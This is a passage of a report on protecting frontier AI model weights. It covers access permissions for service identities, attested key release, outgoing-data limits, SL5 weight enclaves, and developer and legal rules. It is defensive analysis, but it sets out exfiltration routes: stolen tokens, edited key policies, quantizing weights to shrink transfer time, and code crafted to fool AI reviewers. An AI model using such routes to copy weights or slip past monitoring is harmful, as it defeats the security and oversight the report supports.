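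A shared read-only tier suits models that many projects use. Every researcher can read the checkpoints in it, but only the release process can add or change them. If the company in the worked example puts five of its 40 projects' models in the tier, all 204 people who aren't administrators can read those five. About 51 of the resulting pairs already exist, so the total becomes:

648 + 5 × 204 − 51 = 1,617

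That is still less than a fifth of the original 8,400. But the tier makes it easy to share one more model whenever someone asks, and enough exceptions would restore the company's old broad access. An owner should therefore have to justify each addition, and the most valuable models should stay out of the tier.

### Merging and distilling models

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, so one program has to read them all. If the models belong to different projects, a role limited to one project can't read all of them, with or without a session policy.

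The company can instead merge the models in a fixed job, run under a temporary identity that can read only the named checkpoints. The job should save the merged model under the stricter of the original models' access rules. Otherwise, someone with access only to the less protected project could obtain much of the more protected model.

Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. In its common form it needs only the larger model's answers or token probabilities, which an inference server can supply, so a limit on the server is more likely to be the obstacle than a loss of checkpoint access. RAND recommends that companies at SL3 block queries that look like distillation, because a thief could use it to imitate a model without taking the weights. It also recommends limiting how fast one set of credentials can query a model, for example to 100 tokens per second.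 At that speed, a researcher would need about 116 days to generate a billion tokens of training data.

A laboratory can register approved distillation runs and exempt them from these limits. It should also decide in advance how to protect the distilled model, which may have many of the larger model's abilities in a file that is easier to copy.

### Studying internal activations

Researchers can't study a model's internal activations through a server that returns only text. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) gives users full access to the weights, so it doesn't fit any of the restricted interfaces RAND suggests for SL3.

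One of those interfaces lets researchers run any code alongside the weights but limits how much data they can take out. RAND gives a quota of one gigabyte per researcher per month as an example. In the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier, the activations for one token take up 1.3 megabytes, so the quota would cover about 760 tokens, or roughly 570 words. Researchers would have to do their analysis inside the protected environment and take out only the results. RAND says this may require new tools, partly to keep researchers from using up their quota by accident.

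Looser rules for small models would remove some of this burden. A researcher could develop a method on a small model with ordinary software, then move to the protected environment for the final experiments on a large one. This works less well for behavior that appears only in large models. The company shouldn't define "small" by file size alone, since a distilled model can be small and valuable.

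### What OpenAI's stricter research environments cost

OpenAI said in August 2026 that meeting its new security standards had required substantial engineering and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After its July security incident, the company paused frontier model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately to decide whether it could resume.

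OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many workloads involving Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities. The company moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which suggests that it wanted to limit how long the restrictions delayed that research.

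These delays are weak evidence of how much narrower permissions alone slow research. OpenAI reduced standing access as part of a larger program that included stronger isolation of untrusted code, new network barriers and more security testing. OpenAI's monitoring alone used computing power equal to about 20 percent of the inference it monitored. The two-week pause also gave the company time to expand that monitoring. OpenAI doesn't give a separate figure for permissions, and they could account for a small part of the total delay.

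Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites an outside estimate of $4 million to $15 million for the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the incident. The estimate doesn't include the cost of the new restrictions or the delayed research.

SiliconANGLE (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI had divided sensitive work into compartments, which slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together. One person said that "you either had everything or nothing", but added that people were gradually getting access to the particular things they needed. This is one person's impression of how the company handled secrets in general. Still, it suggests that some of these problems arose because the compartments were too coarse, and a catalogue of named checkpoints could reduce them.

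### How many people should have access?

The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company drastically reduces that number, for example to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

Under the risk per account assumed earlier, reducing the group with access from 210 people to 30 lowers the yearly chance that attackers get one of its accounts from 19 percent to 3 percent. A smaller group is also easier to screen and monitor.

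The case against narrowing access is that research depends on many people using the weights. The company in the worked example would have 30 authorized people for 40 projects. Other researchers would have to ask one of the 30 each time they needed to start a merge or open a checkpoint. The 30 would become a bottleneck and might approve requests without examining them.

RAND's SL3 benchmark sets separate limits for different kinds of access. Up to 100 people may run any code on the weights with restricted output, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. RAND argues that restricted interfaces can greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. The two groups of experts may therefore disagree less than they seem to, since a company could let hundreds of people use a model while only 20 can copy it. The section "Can a workload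 use weights without being able to copy them?" covers whether this is technically possible.

Any of these limits should count effective readers, not just the people on an access list.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found a similar dispute over protecting algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. Experts on both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that strict measures had large drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks in particular organizations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect strict protection to disrupt work more for insights than for weights, because insights are spread across people, conversations and documents, while a company can keep weights in one place.

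### Workarounds

People who can't get access quickly often get it another way. In *How users bypass access control*, Bartsch and Sasse (2012) studied the experiences of 118 people at a multinational company. Permission problems reduced productivity and security, because people got around the rules, for example by sharing passwords. Most of the problems came from the process for changing permissions, including long waits and inexperienced decision makers.

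To work around narrowed access on a training platform, a researcher might ask a colleague to copy a checkpoint to a folder they can both read, or to send a signed link. RAND's SL2 benchmark notes that researchers may copy weights to a separate server to use them, and calls for companies either to prevent this or to search for the copies regularly. The renewal of Microsoft's expired link was probably a workaround too.

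*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) found that administrators often use trial and error and grant too much access, partly because error messages don't explain what is missing. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou) reports that 38.1 percent of the cases in that study introduced a security mistake. Such mistakes tend to last, because users complain when they are denied access but rarely when they have too much.

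Better information can help administrators fix access problems faster and more securely. Shen and colleagues built a tool that tries out changes to a system's settings and shows administrators several ways to allow a denied request, along with what else each change would permit. They tested it on five real problems with 20 people, 11 of whom were professionals. The share of insecure fixes fell from 44 percent to 2 percent, and the time to diagnose a problem fell by 62 percent. The test was small and involved general server software, so the gains for cloud storage could differ. But a training platform can apply the same idea with error messages that name the missing folder and permission and link to a request for exactly that access.

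None of these studies concerns an AI laboratory. Laboratories don't appear to have published figures on how often they deny legitimate reads, how long researchers wait for access, or how many researchers copy checkpoints elsewhere.

Granting narrow access quickly is a better response to workarounds than granting broad access. People with enough permissions have no reason to share passwords, but broad access makes any single compromise much worse, as OpenAI learned from the credential that many of its workloads shared. Bartsch and Sasse recommend simple procedures for changing permissions. According to the USENIX interview with Travis McPeak, Netflix's security team restores a permission after a quick conversation instead of a formal review, because its trimming tool will remove the permission again if nobody uses it.

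### What a laboratory could measure

Sanders and Yue (2018) point out in *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* that access policies are always imperfect and must balance the risk of granting too much access against the effort of correcting policies that grant too little. A laboratory can measure the risk by counting person-project pairs. Three other figures would measure the effects on research.

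**Reads denied in error.** This is the share of legitimate attempts to read a checkpoint that the system blocks:

wrongful denial rate = legitimate reads denied ÷ all legitimate reads attempted

The laboratory could treat a denial as an error if the same person or job gets access to that checkpoint within a week. It should count each pair of job and checkpoint once, however many storage requests the download takes. At ByteDance's 109 evaluations a day, an error rate of 1 percent would block about one a day.

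The laboratory should report the time taken to grant the slowest 5 percent of access requests separately, along with the GPU-hours lost, because an average can hide the worst delays. If 95 percent of requests take five minutes and the rest wait 10 hours until morning, the median is five minutes, but a large training job may be among those that wait. The laboratory can also use request records to improve its access rules. According to ramimac.me, which lists case studies of temporary cloud access at companies such as Coinbase and Spotify, a company can use these records to find the most common requests and reduce them.

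The laboratory can find copies outside controlled storage by searching disks, buckets and experiment trackers for files whose checksums match known checkpoints. Converted or fine-tuned copies have different checksums, so the laboratory also has to look for large files in common weight formats and find out where they came from.

These figures are most useful together. If denials fall after a rule change while outside copies increase, researchers may have stopped asking for access. A laboratory could separate the effect of narrower permissions from that of other security measures by first narrowing permissions on a randomly chosen half of its projects, then comparing the two halves for a few months.

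## Can a workload use weights without being able to copy them?

Most workloads can use weights without being able to copy them, by sending requests to an inference server. The server itself still needs a readable copy because, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet mature enough for large models. A company can restrict which requests the server accepts, release the decryption key only to approved software, and limit how fast data can leave the server.

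### Narrow interfaces to the weights

At SL3, RAND recommends that even authorized users access the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult. It suggests three kinds of interface, and a company can use different ones for different work.

The narrowest interface is a fixed service that accepts text and returns the model's tokens or their probabilities. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, RAND proposes giving trusted researchers two more functions. One accepts embedding vectors, the lists of numbers that represent the input, and returns the final layer's output. The other accepts gradients for the final layer and returns the gradients of the inputs.

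The security team has to consider what people could do by calling a function many times. If a function returns a single weight, a program could copy the whole model by calling it once for every weight. RAND also warns against letting users run the model with any loss function (the formula that measures the model's errors), because an engineer could easily use the results to extract the weights.

The interface described earlier, which runs any code but limits what comes out, is more flexible. RAND's example is a server with one connection for incoming code and data and another that sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour. RAND suggests keeping the total output below 1 percent of the weights' size per year, or 20 gigabytes for a 2-terabyte model. With 50 accounts, RAND's example of a maximum number, the monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher would allow 600 gigabytes a year. A company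 that uses individual quotas therefore also needs a limit on the total.

The most flexible option is an isolated network. Researchers can run any code and produce unlimited output on it, but its computers have no outside connections, and nobody may carry storage devices in or out. RAND considers this promising for the most demanding work, though expensive and hard to scale.

| Interface | Work it suits | Work it can't serve |
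|---|---|---|
| Fixed service | Tests of answers and probabilities, standard fine-tuning | Examining or editing individual weights, merging models, trying new loss functions |
| Any code, limited output | Merging, compression tests, analysis of activations beside the model | Exporting large sets of activations, moving a new checkpoint elsewhere |
| Isolated network | Almost any experiment on the weights | Work from an ordinary office computer, experiments that need the internet |

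Researchers would have to move their existing interpretability software to the isolated network or rewrite it for one of the other interfaces.

Anyone who can edit a fixed service's code can make the service return the weights, so the code also needs protection. At SL3, RAND calls for two people to approve each update to sensitive code. At SL4, it adds a delay, for example 24 hours, so that an attacker who controls several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight.

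### How attested key release works

A service that holds the weights usually reads them from a bucket when it starts. A thief who steals the service's access token can bypass its interface and download the checkpoint directly. Encrypting the checkpoint with an ordinary cloud key may not prevent this, because the service's identity often has permission to decrypt as well as to read.

Confidential computing can close this gap. The hardware isolates a program's memory from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. It can also sign a statement identifying the software running in the isolated area, which is called attestation. The exchange below follows Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*.

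1. The company encrypts the checkpoint and puts it in a bucket. It gives a key service a list of approved software, identified by measurements, which are short codes calculated from the program's files. Any change to the files changes the code.
2. The orchestrator starts the program in a confidential virtual machine, and the system measures the software as it loads.
3. The program asks the key service for the decryption key. The key service sends a nonce, a random number that it will accept only once.
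4. The program obtains a signed attestation document with the measurements, the nonce, and a temporary public key. The evidence covers both the CPU and the GPU.
5. The key service checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with its list. In NVIDIA's version for virtual machines, it also checks the requester's identity.
6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the program that created the temporary key can open the reply.
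7. The program decrypts the checkpoint in protected memory and starts answering requests.

The service identity can still read the bucket, but it gets only encrypted files. Decrypting them requires separate access to a key, as in the AWS setup described earlier, but here only approved software can get the key.

A thief who uses the stolen token on another machine gets a file they can't open. Replaying a recorded attestation document doesn't work either, because the nonce has changed. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the method also stops cluster administrators from reading the program's memory and attackers from taking unencrypted weights off a machine's disk.

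A serving machine needs the key only when it loads the model. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until then, which can also reduce standing access.

### What attestation doesn't stop

Attestation proves which software is running but doesn't show that the software is safe. If an approved evaluation harness opens a malicious pickle file, the file's code runs inside the protected area and can access the readable weights. An approved service that hands out any file a user asks for is still a confused deputy. NVIDIA lists vulnerable inference code among the dangers its system doesn't cover, along with a compromised key administrator, physical attacks, and side channels, which leak information through signs such as timing.

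The key administrator is the most relevant of these to service identities. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a company's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in a bucket, and edits the key's policy so that they can decrypt the weights without a protected machine.

A company can avoid this by running its own key service on a separate machine or inside the protected area. Both are difficult to build. Running the service inside the protected area keeps the key from ever leaving it, which RAND requires at SL4, but on some current systems the service has nowhere permanent to store the key.

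Unencrypted copies are another weakness. Companies usually train a model outside the protected area and encrypt it afterwards, so readable checkpoints may remain in the original bucket. The company has to either destroy those copies or train the model inside the protected area.

Protecting training this way is harder because researchers often change their code. If the key service approves every new version automatically, a researcher can add a line that copies the weights, but having a person review every version slows experiments. Attested release therefore suits deployment and routine evaluation better than notebooks.

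Even a careful review of each function may not be enough. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that someone could extract data by combining operations that are individually authorized. They suggest restricting the chip to programs that the company has checked for such combinations, or using hardware that verifies the order of operations. The hardware idea comes from a 2024 research design, and current commercial chips don't offer it.

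### Support on AI chips in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, according to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025). The CPU also needs protection, because the program running on it handles the weights before passing them to the GPU.

In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, but RAND considered it too immature for production use on GPUs. NVIDIA has since made a system for running confidential programs on Kubernetes generally available. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list support for the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000. The H100, H200 and B200 can also run in multi-GPU groups, though the H100 and H200 need a separate mode for this. Every GPU on a machine has to be in confidential mode, so a company can't mix protected and ordinary jobs on it.

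Large models need more than one machine. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 2 terabytes of weights would take at least 25 of them. NVIDIA's system assigns the GPUs of one machine to one protected virtual machine, so the connections between machines need their own protection.

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, addresses part of this problem. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* calls it the first platform to provide confidential computing across a whole rack and says it encrypts every connection between its chips. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists 11 cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave.

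In October 2026, NVIDIA added a bare-metal option to its confidential computing service, for customers that rent an entire server for their own use. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that the option lets frontier developers run sensitive workloads on other companies' servers while protecting their models and data.

Jang reports in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's TPUs did not yet support the technology. This matters to a developer such as Anthropic, which uses TPUs and Amazon's chips as well as NVIDIA's, because a thief can target the least protected copy of the weights.

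A company can also attach an ordinary chip to a protected CPU and let only the protected program use it. But the weights then travel to the chip unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach isn't completely secure.

Outsiders have only partly been able to check NVIDIA's design. NVIDIA hasn't published full specifications, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) uses scattered sources and experiments to piece together how the H100 generation works. In CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, a test of H100 machines on Google Cloud, the main attestation steps worked as expected. The testers couldn't independently verify the built-in software that the whole process depends on, so customers have to trust the manufacturers.

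Thiergart and colleagues found that the newer Blackwell chips, including the B200, also fall short of SL5. Blackwell relies on the CPU's protected area to isolate the GPU's memory and verify its code, and commercial designs don't aim to resist physical attacks. These chips can already help a developer keep out criminals, but a developer that expects a leading state to attack its data center shouldn't rely on them alone.

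### Limits on outgoing data

If approved software is flawed or an insider controls it, a company can still limit how fast the weights leave. The time a thief needs depends on the file's size and the speed of the connection:

transfer time = size in bits ÷ bits per second

A 2-terabyte checkpoint contains 16 trillion bits. Copying it takes 160 seconds at 100 gigabits per second but about 185 days at 1 megabit per second, which gives the company much more time to notice the copying.

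These times are too long if the thief can run code next to the checkpoint. Suppose only a third of the file is weights, as in the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, and each weight takes 32 bits. The thief could discard the optimizer state and round each weight to 4 bits, which leaves 83 gigabytes. RAND notes that models rounded this way still perform decently.

| Limit on outgoing data | Whole checkpoint | Weights alone, rounded to 4 bits |
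|---|---:|---:|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 11 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 8 days |
| 5 percent of the checkpoint's size per year | 20 years | 10 months |
| 1 percent of the checkpoint's size per year | 100 years | 4 years |

The 5 percent figure is RAND's example for SL4, where hardware enforces the limit across all connections combined. If a company calculates the limit from the size of the full checkpoint, a thief could take a usable model in less than a year. RAND therefore advises companies to assume the useful size is at least 10 times smaller than the actual size. In this example, the useful size is 24 times smaller.

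The boundary where the limit applies also has to enclose the right systems. A run like Solar Open's, which saves 1.3 terabytes every 2.2 hours, sends an average of 1.3 gigabits per second to storage. If the storage bucket is outside the boundary, a 1-megabit-per-second limit makes training impossible, so the company has to put the bucket inside.

Even then, a limit on the training machines' connections won't slow a thief who has a stolen access token if the bucket accepts requests from other networks, because the download goes straight from the storage service to the thief. A copy to another bucket through the provider's transfer service may also bypass the limited connection. The company has to block both routes at the bucket before it can rely on the transfer times in the table.

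### Anthropic's controls and the dispute over their value

Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as preliminary and more experimental than its other new security measures. The limits restrict how data leaves the environments that hold weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth suggests theft.

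Anthropic expects the limits eventually to be low enough that a thief who had compromised much of its systems would still find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. It doesn't give the current limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. The work required Anthropic to find out how data leaves its systems, which has already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic also sees the limits as preparation for moving weights to networks with no outside connections, if that becomes necessary.

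The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 strongly disagreed about limits on output. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and that companies could introduce them without much effect on legitimate work. Others thought the limits were ineffective and would severely harm that work.

How much a bandwidth limit interferes with work depends heavily on what the work sends out. At about four bytes per token, a 1-megabit-per-second connection can carry roughly 31,000 tokens of text per second, enough for many evaluations at once. Sending the activations for a single token of the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 10 seconds. A low limit therefore interferes much less if researchers analyze activations in the same environment as the weights. A very large public chat service might need a higher limit even if it sends only text.

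### Weight enclaves in the SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues make a physical limit on outgoing data a central part of their draft standard, published in March 2026. They would put training, fine-tuning, inference and interpretability research on the most sensitive models in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that run only tested and signed code. Hardware would limit outgoing data so that a thief couldn't remove the weights in a useful amount of time, even if nobody noticed the attempt. (The rest of the standard belongs to "What do AI developers, standards and laws require of service identities?")

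The draft sets no single speed limit, because the right one depends on the model's size and the expected attackers. A laboratory could stay within its limit by combining results inside the enclave or by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before sending them out.

Each enclave has to be in one building and can't connect directly to other enclaves over a network. Data too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. This could rule out training one model across several sites, because the machines normally exchange large amounts of data throughout the run. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges on physical media as one speculative way to continue such training, and list the problem as an open question.

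The limit also depends on the model being much larger than the outputs researchers need. A 10-gigabyte distilled model would cross a 1-megabit-per-second connection in 22 hours, so a laboratory would have to protect it another way.

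## What do AI developers, standards and laws require of service identities?

Most published rules on access to model weights are written for people who request access, and few mention programs that already have it. The clearest exceptions are the EU's code of practice and the general security controls of NIST, the US standards institute. Anthropic's best-known rule covers only employees, and the current policies of OpenAI and Google are too general to show whether they cover service identities. This gap matters because a company could require every employee to get approval before opening a checkpoint without restricting who can act as a service identity that can already read it.

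### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) is the most detailed account from any of the three companies. OpenAI's research clusters then ran on Azure and Kubernetes. Staff requested access through AccessManager, an internal program that sent each request to approvers named in a policy. More than one person had to approve access to storage holding weights, and grants for sensitive resources expired unless someone renewed them. OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest specific roles to people searching for a resource, so that they would rely less on broad ones.

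OpenAI's AccessManager managed access for researchers and developers. Kubernetes policies were meant to enforce least privilege for research workloads, so that each account had only the permissions it needed. OpenAI also kept credentials and service accounts in a key management service, which released them only to "authorized workloads and users". OpenAI didn't explain how a training job got permission to read a checkpoint, or whether that permission expired.

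OpenAI also required more than one person to approve infrastructure code before it was merged for deployment, and it restricted who could start the pipelines that built the code. These controls make it harder to act as an identity by changing the code it will run, one of the routes described earlier. However, OpenAI described the approval rule for infrastructure, not for researchers' experiments, and allowed exceptions with other safeguards.

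Some of this is now out of date. OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, a job advertisement, describes a team that protects weights across several clouds, not just Azure. OpenAI's current public rules are in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. For unreleased weights, the rules list encryption, monitoring, multi-factor authentication, approval by several people, and detailed logs. They also limit interface access to "authorized personnel" and call for regular reviews of that access.

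Read strictly, that limit covers only personnel, so it doesn't apply to service identities, which are programs. OpenAI describes its list as incomplete, so it may have stricter internal rules for software. But many research workloads shared a credential before its July 2026 incident, which suggests that its practice fell short of the 2024 description. In August, OpenAI reported removing potentially vulnerable shared services and reducing standing privileges, which also suggests that some workloads had not been held to least privilege.

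### Anthropic

Since May 2025, Anthropic has described a two-party rule for "any employee needing access to model weights". The employee has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A training job can't take these steps, so it must get access some other way. Anthropic also lists role-based access with least privilege, but doesn't say whether this covers service identities.

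Anthropic also doesn't say whether starting a job counts as needing access. If it doesn't count, an employee could use the job's identity to reach the weights without a second person's approval.

The rule is part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that Anthropic designed mainly against criminals and other attackers without a state's resources. ASL-3 covers what Anthropic calls basic insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights. It excludes insiders who have persistent access to those systems or can request temporary access. A researcher who starts training jobs every day probably belongs to the excluded group. The two-party rule and the monitoring may still hinder such a person, but Anthropic didn't claim that ASL-3 would stop them.

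Other ASL-3 measures apply to the code that service identities run. Anthropic requires every change to sensitive code to be cryptographically signed, and some changes need extra reviews. Outside partners that host its models must have several people review code and control who can approve a deployment. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, commits the company to maintaining or improving on the ASL-3 protections but allows their details to change. Anthropic could therefore replace the two-party rule with something it considers equally strong. For models that can automate AI research, the company also plans to collect logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for insider threats. It counts AI systems as insiders, which makes the plan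 more relevant to service identities, since AI agents work under them.

At that level of capability, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. It doesn't commit to meeting that security standard on its own, because it argues that the overall risk also depends on what other developers do.

### Google

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also governs Google DeepMind's models, lists "identity and access management practices" among its protections for weights. On Google's cloud, identity and access management includes service accounts, but the framework has no specific rule for them.

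For models that could greatly help with weapons or cyberattacks, Google recommends a level it calls 2+. This starts from RAND's SL2 and may add background checks for people with sensitive access and sandboxes for programs that process untrusted files. Background checks don't limit a program's permissions, but a sandbox can help with the malicious checkpoints described earlier if the sandboxed program can't get the machine's broader access token.

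For models that have substantially sped up AI development, Google recommends level 3, with measures to "prevent unilateral access". That suggests approval by two people, but it isn't clear whether a scheduled job that reads a checkpoint would count as unilateral access.

Google adopts RAND's security goals but not the concrete measures RAND lists for each level. Google can also decide that weaker security is adequate, for example if that security matches what other developers apply to similar models. An outsider therefore can't use Google's framework to show that the company must limit a particular service identity.

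### RAND and the SL5 Standard

One of RAND's main recommendations in 2024 was to gather all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems with access controls. This also reduces the number of service identities to watch, because each storage location has its own readers. At SL2, RAND adds the searches for stray copies mentioned earlier, and at SL3 it allows nobody persistent access. Its limits on how many people may run code on the weights or copy them don't count service identities. A company that also applied the SL3 ban on persistent access to software would have to replace standing permissions with credentials for each run, as in the broker design above.

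The draft SL5 Standard, which comes from a task force at a nonprofit, has more direct rules for software. The aim is to let American laboratories reach SL5 within months of choosing to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed, but Thiergart and colleagues caution that contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

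Four of the draft's rules matter most here:

- Only tested and signed code may run in the enclaves that hold the weights. Interactive coding environments are banned there, which rules out notebooks.
- Each AI chip in an enclave has to prove its identity with a key built into the hardware before it connects to anything.
- Experiments that AI models write and run themselves have to stay outside the enclaves, in confined environments with limited privileges.
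- Two authorized people have to approve sensitive operations on the weights, and one of them must have the highest level of vetting. Each laboratory decides which operations this covers.

The draft has no least-privilege rule of its own and no rule for service accounts. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay, a set of additions to NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53. They included only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. Ordinary account controls still come from the catalog.

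### NIST

The catalog's least-privilege control applies to software processes that act for users as well as to the users themselves, and another control requires services to prove their identity before they communicate. NIST's 2024 guidance on developing generative AI, SP 800-218A, applies more directly. It extends an older rule for stored code to model weights, so that only authorized people, tools and services should have access to them.

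A developer that followed this guidance would have to justify each service identity's access to the weights, but the guidance is voluntary for private companies. Anthropic says its security program incorporates SP 800-53 and NIST's framework for secure software, though it doesn't list the controls it uses. In 2025, NIST began work on overlays for AI systems, including one for AI developers, and on a cybersecurity profile for AI.

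### European and American law

The security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal rule on service identities. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign the chapter agree to authorize only the software and people that need access to unreleased weights, and to audit that access at least every six months. They may use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

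For a company with 40 projects, this would mean reviewing the notebook and evaluation harness roles as well as the list of employees. A reviewer could reasonably ask why an orchestrator that never opens checkpoints has permission to read them.

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of how it follows the code. Where the code refers to software and people, the framework refers only to personnel, so the public can't tell from it how OpenAI applies the rule to software. This doesn't show that OpenAI breaks the code, because a summary can leave out details.

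California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't prescribe any access controls, but developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company promises to limit employees' access and doesn't mention software, a service identity with broad access may not break that promise.

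The law's reporting rules count the theft of weights as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury, so a developer that discovered a copied checkpoint might not have to report it under those rules.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on published frameworks and leaves the choice of access controls to the developer. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

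### Two-person approval and unattended jobs

Two-person approval works when a person asks to open a checkpoint, but the delays described earlier make it unworkable for a training job that restarts at night.

Routine evaluations have the same problem on a larger scale. At ByteDance's rate of about 109 a day, two approvers who each spent two minutes on every request would together spend more than seven hours a day on approvals. They might also stop reading the requests because so many would be similar.

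A company can instead have two people approve what the job will do, before it starts:

1. Two people review a specific version of the code, its settings, and the folders it may read and write.
2. The build system signs that version.
3. When the run starts, the broker checks the signature and issues credentials for those folders only.
4. After a crash, the orchestrator restarts the same version, and the broker renews the credentials automatically.
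5. Any change to the code, settings or folders requires a new approval.

The settings need review because a harmless program can send a checkpoint to the wrong place if someone changes the output address. Changes to the broker's rules also need a second person's approval, or anyone who can edit them could bypass the whole process. The broker must also verify that the machine is running the approved code. Without attestation, it has to rely on the orchestrator's report, which a thief who controls the orchestrator could falsify.

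None of this stops a thief who takes over the approved job while it runs, so its credentials still have to be narrow. Like attested key release, the method suits stable programs better than research code that changes several times a day. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, which could reduce the burden. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may design code to fool AI reviewers. An AI review therefore shouldn't replace either of the two people when the code can read the weights.

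OpenAI had several people approve infrastructure code, and Anthropic requires signatures and extra reviews for some repositories, but neither has said publicly that two people must approve the code of every job that reads weights. The SL5 draft comes closest to requiring this, because it allows only tested and signed code near the weights and lets each laboratory decide which operations need two people.

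### Rules and public evidence

| Text | Status | Are service identities covered? | Public evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research infrastructure, 2024 | Company's description; partly out of date | Partly: workloads and stored credentials, but no stated rule for jobs that read weights | Mentions an outside penetration test; no results |
| OpenAI, governance framework, May 2026 | In force; serves as its framework under SB 53 and the EU code | Not named; interface access is for "personnel" | Security certifications and audits of the company as a whole |
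| Anthropic, ASL-3 report, May 2025 | Describes controls that the current policy promises to maintain or improve | Not named; the two-party rule is for employees | Certifications; mentions outside audits |
| Anthropic, scaling policy, July 2026 | Voluntary policy | Not named; AI systems count as insiders | Risk reports every three to six months; yearly outside review of procedures |
| Google, safety framework, April 2026 | Voluntary policy | Not named; a general reference to access management | Mentions penetration tests; no results |
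| RAND's security levels, 2024 | Voluntary benchmarks | Mostly through rules on storage, interfaces and code | None required |
| Thiergart and colleagues, SL5 draft, March 2026 | Early draft | Software and chips, but not service accounts | None yet |
| NIST SP 800-53 and SP 800-218A | Voluntary for private companies | Yes, as processes, tools and services | Companies cite them without listing controls |
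| EU code of practice, security chapter | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the AI Act | Yes, as software | Published summaries; fuller reports go to regulators |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not named | Each developer's published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Not named | Published frameworks, once the law applies |
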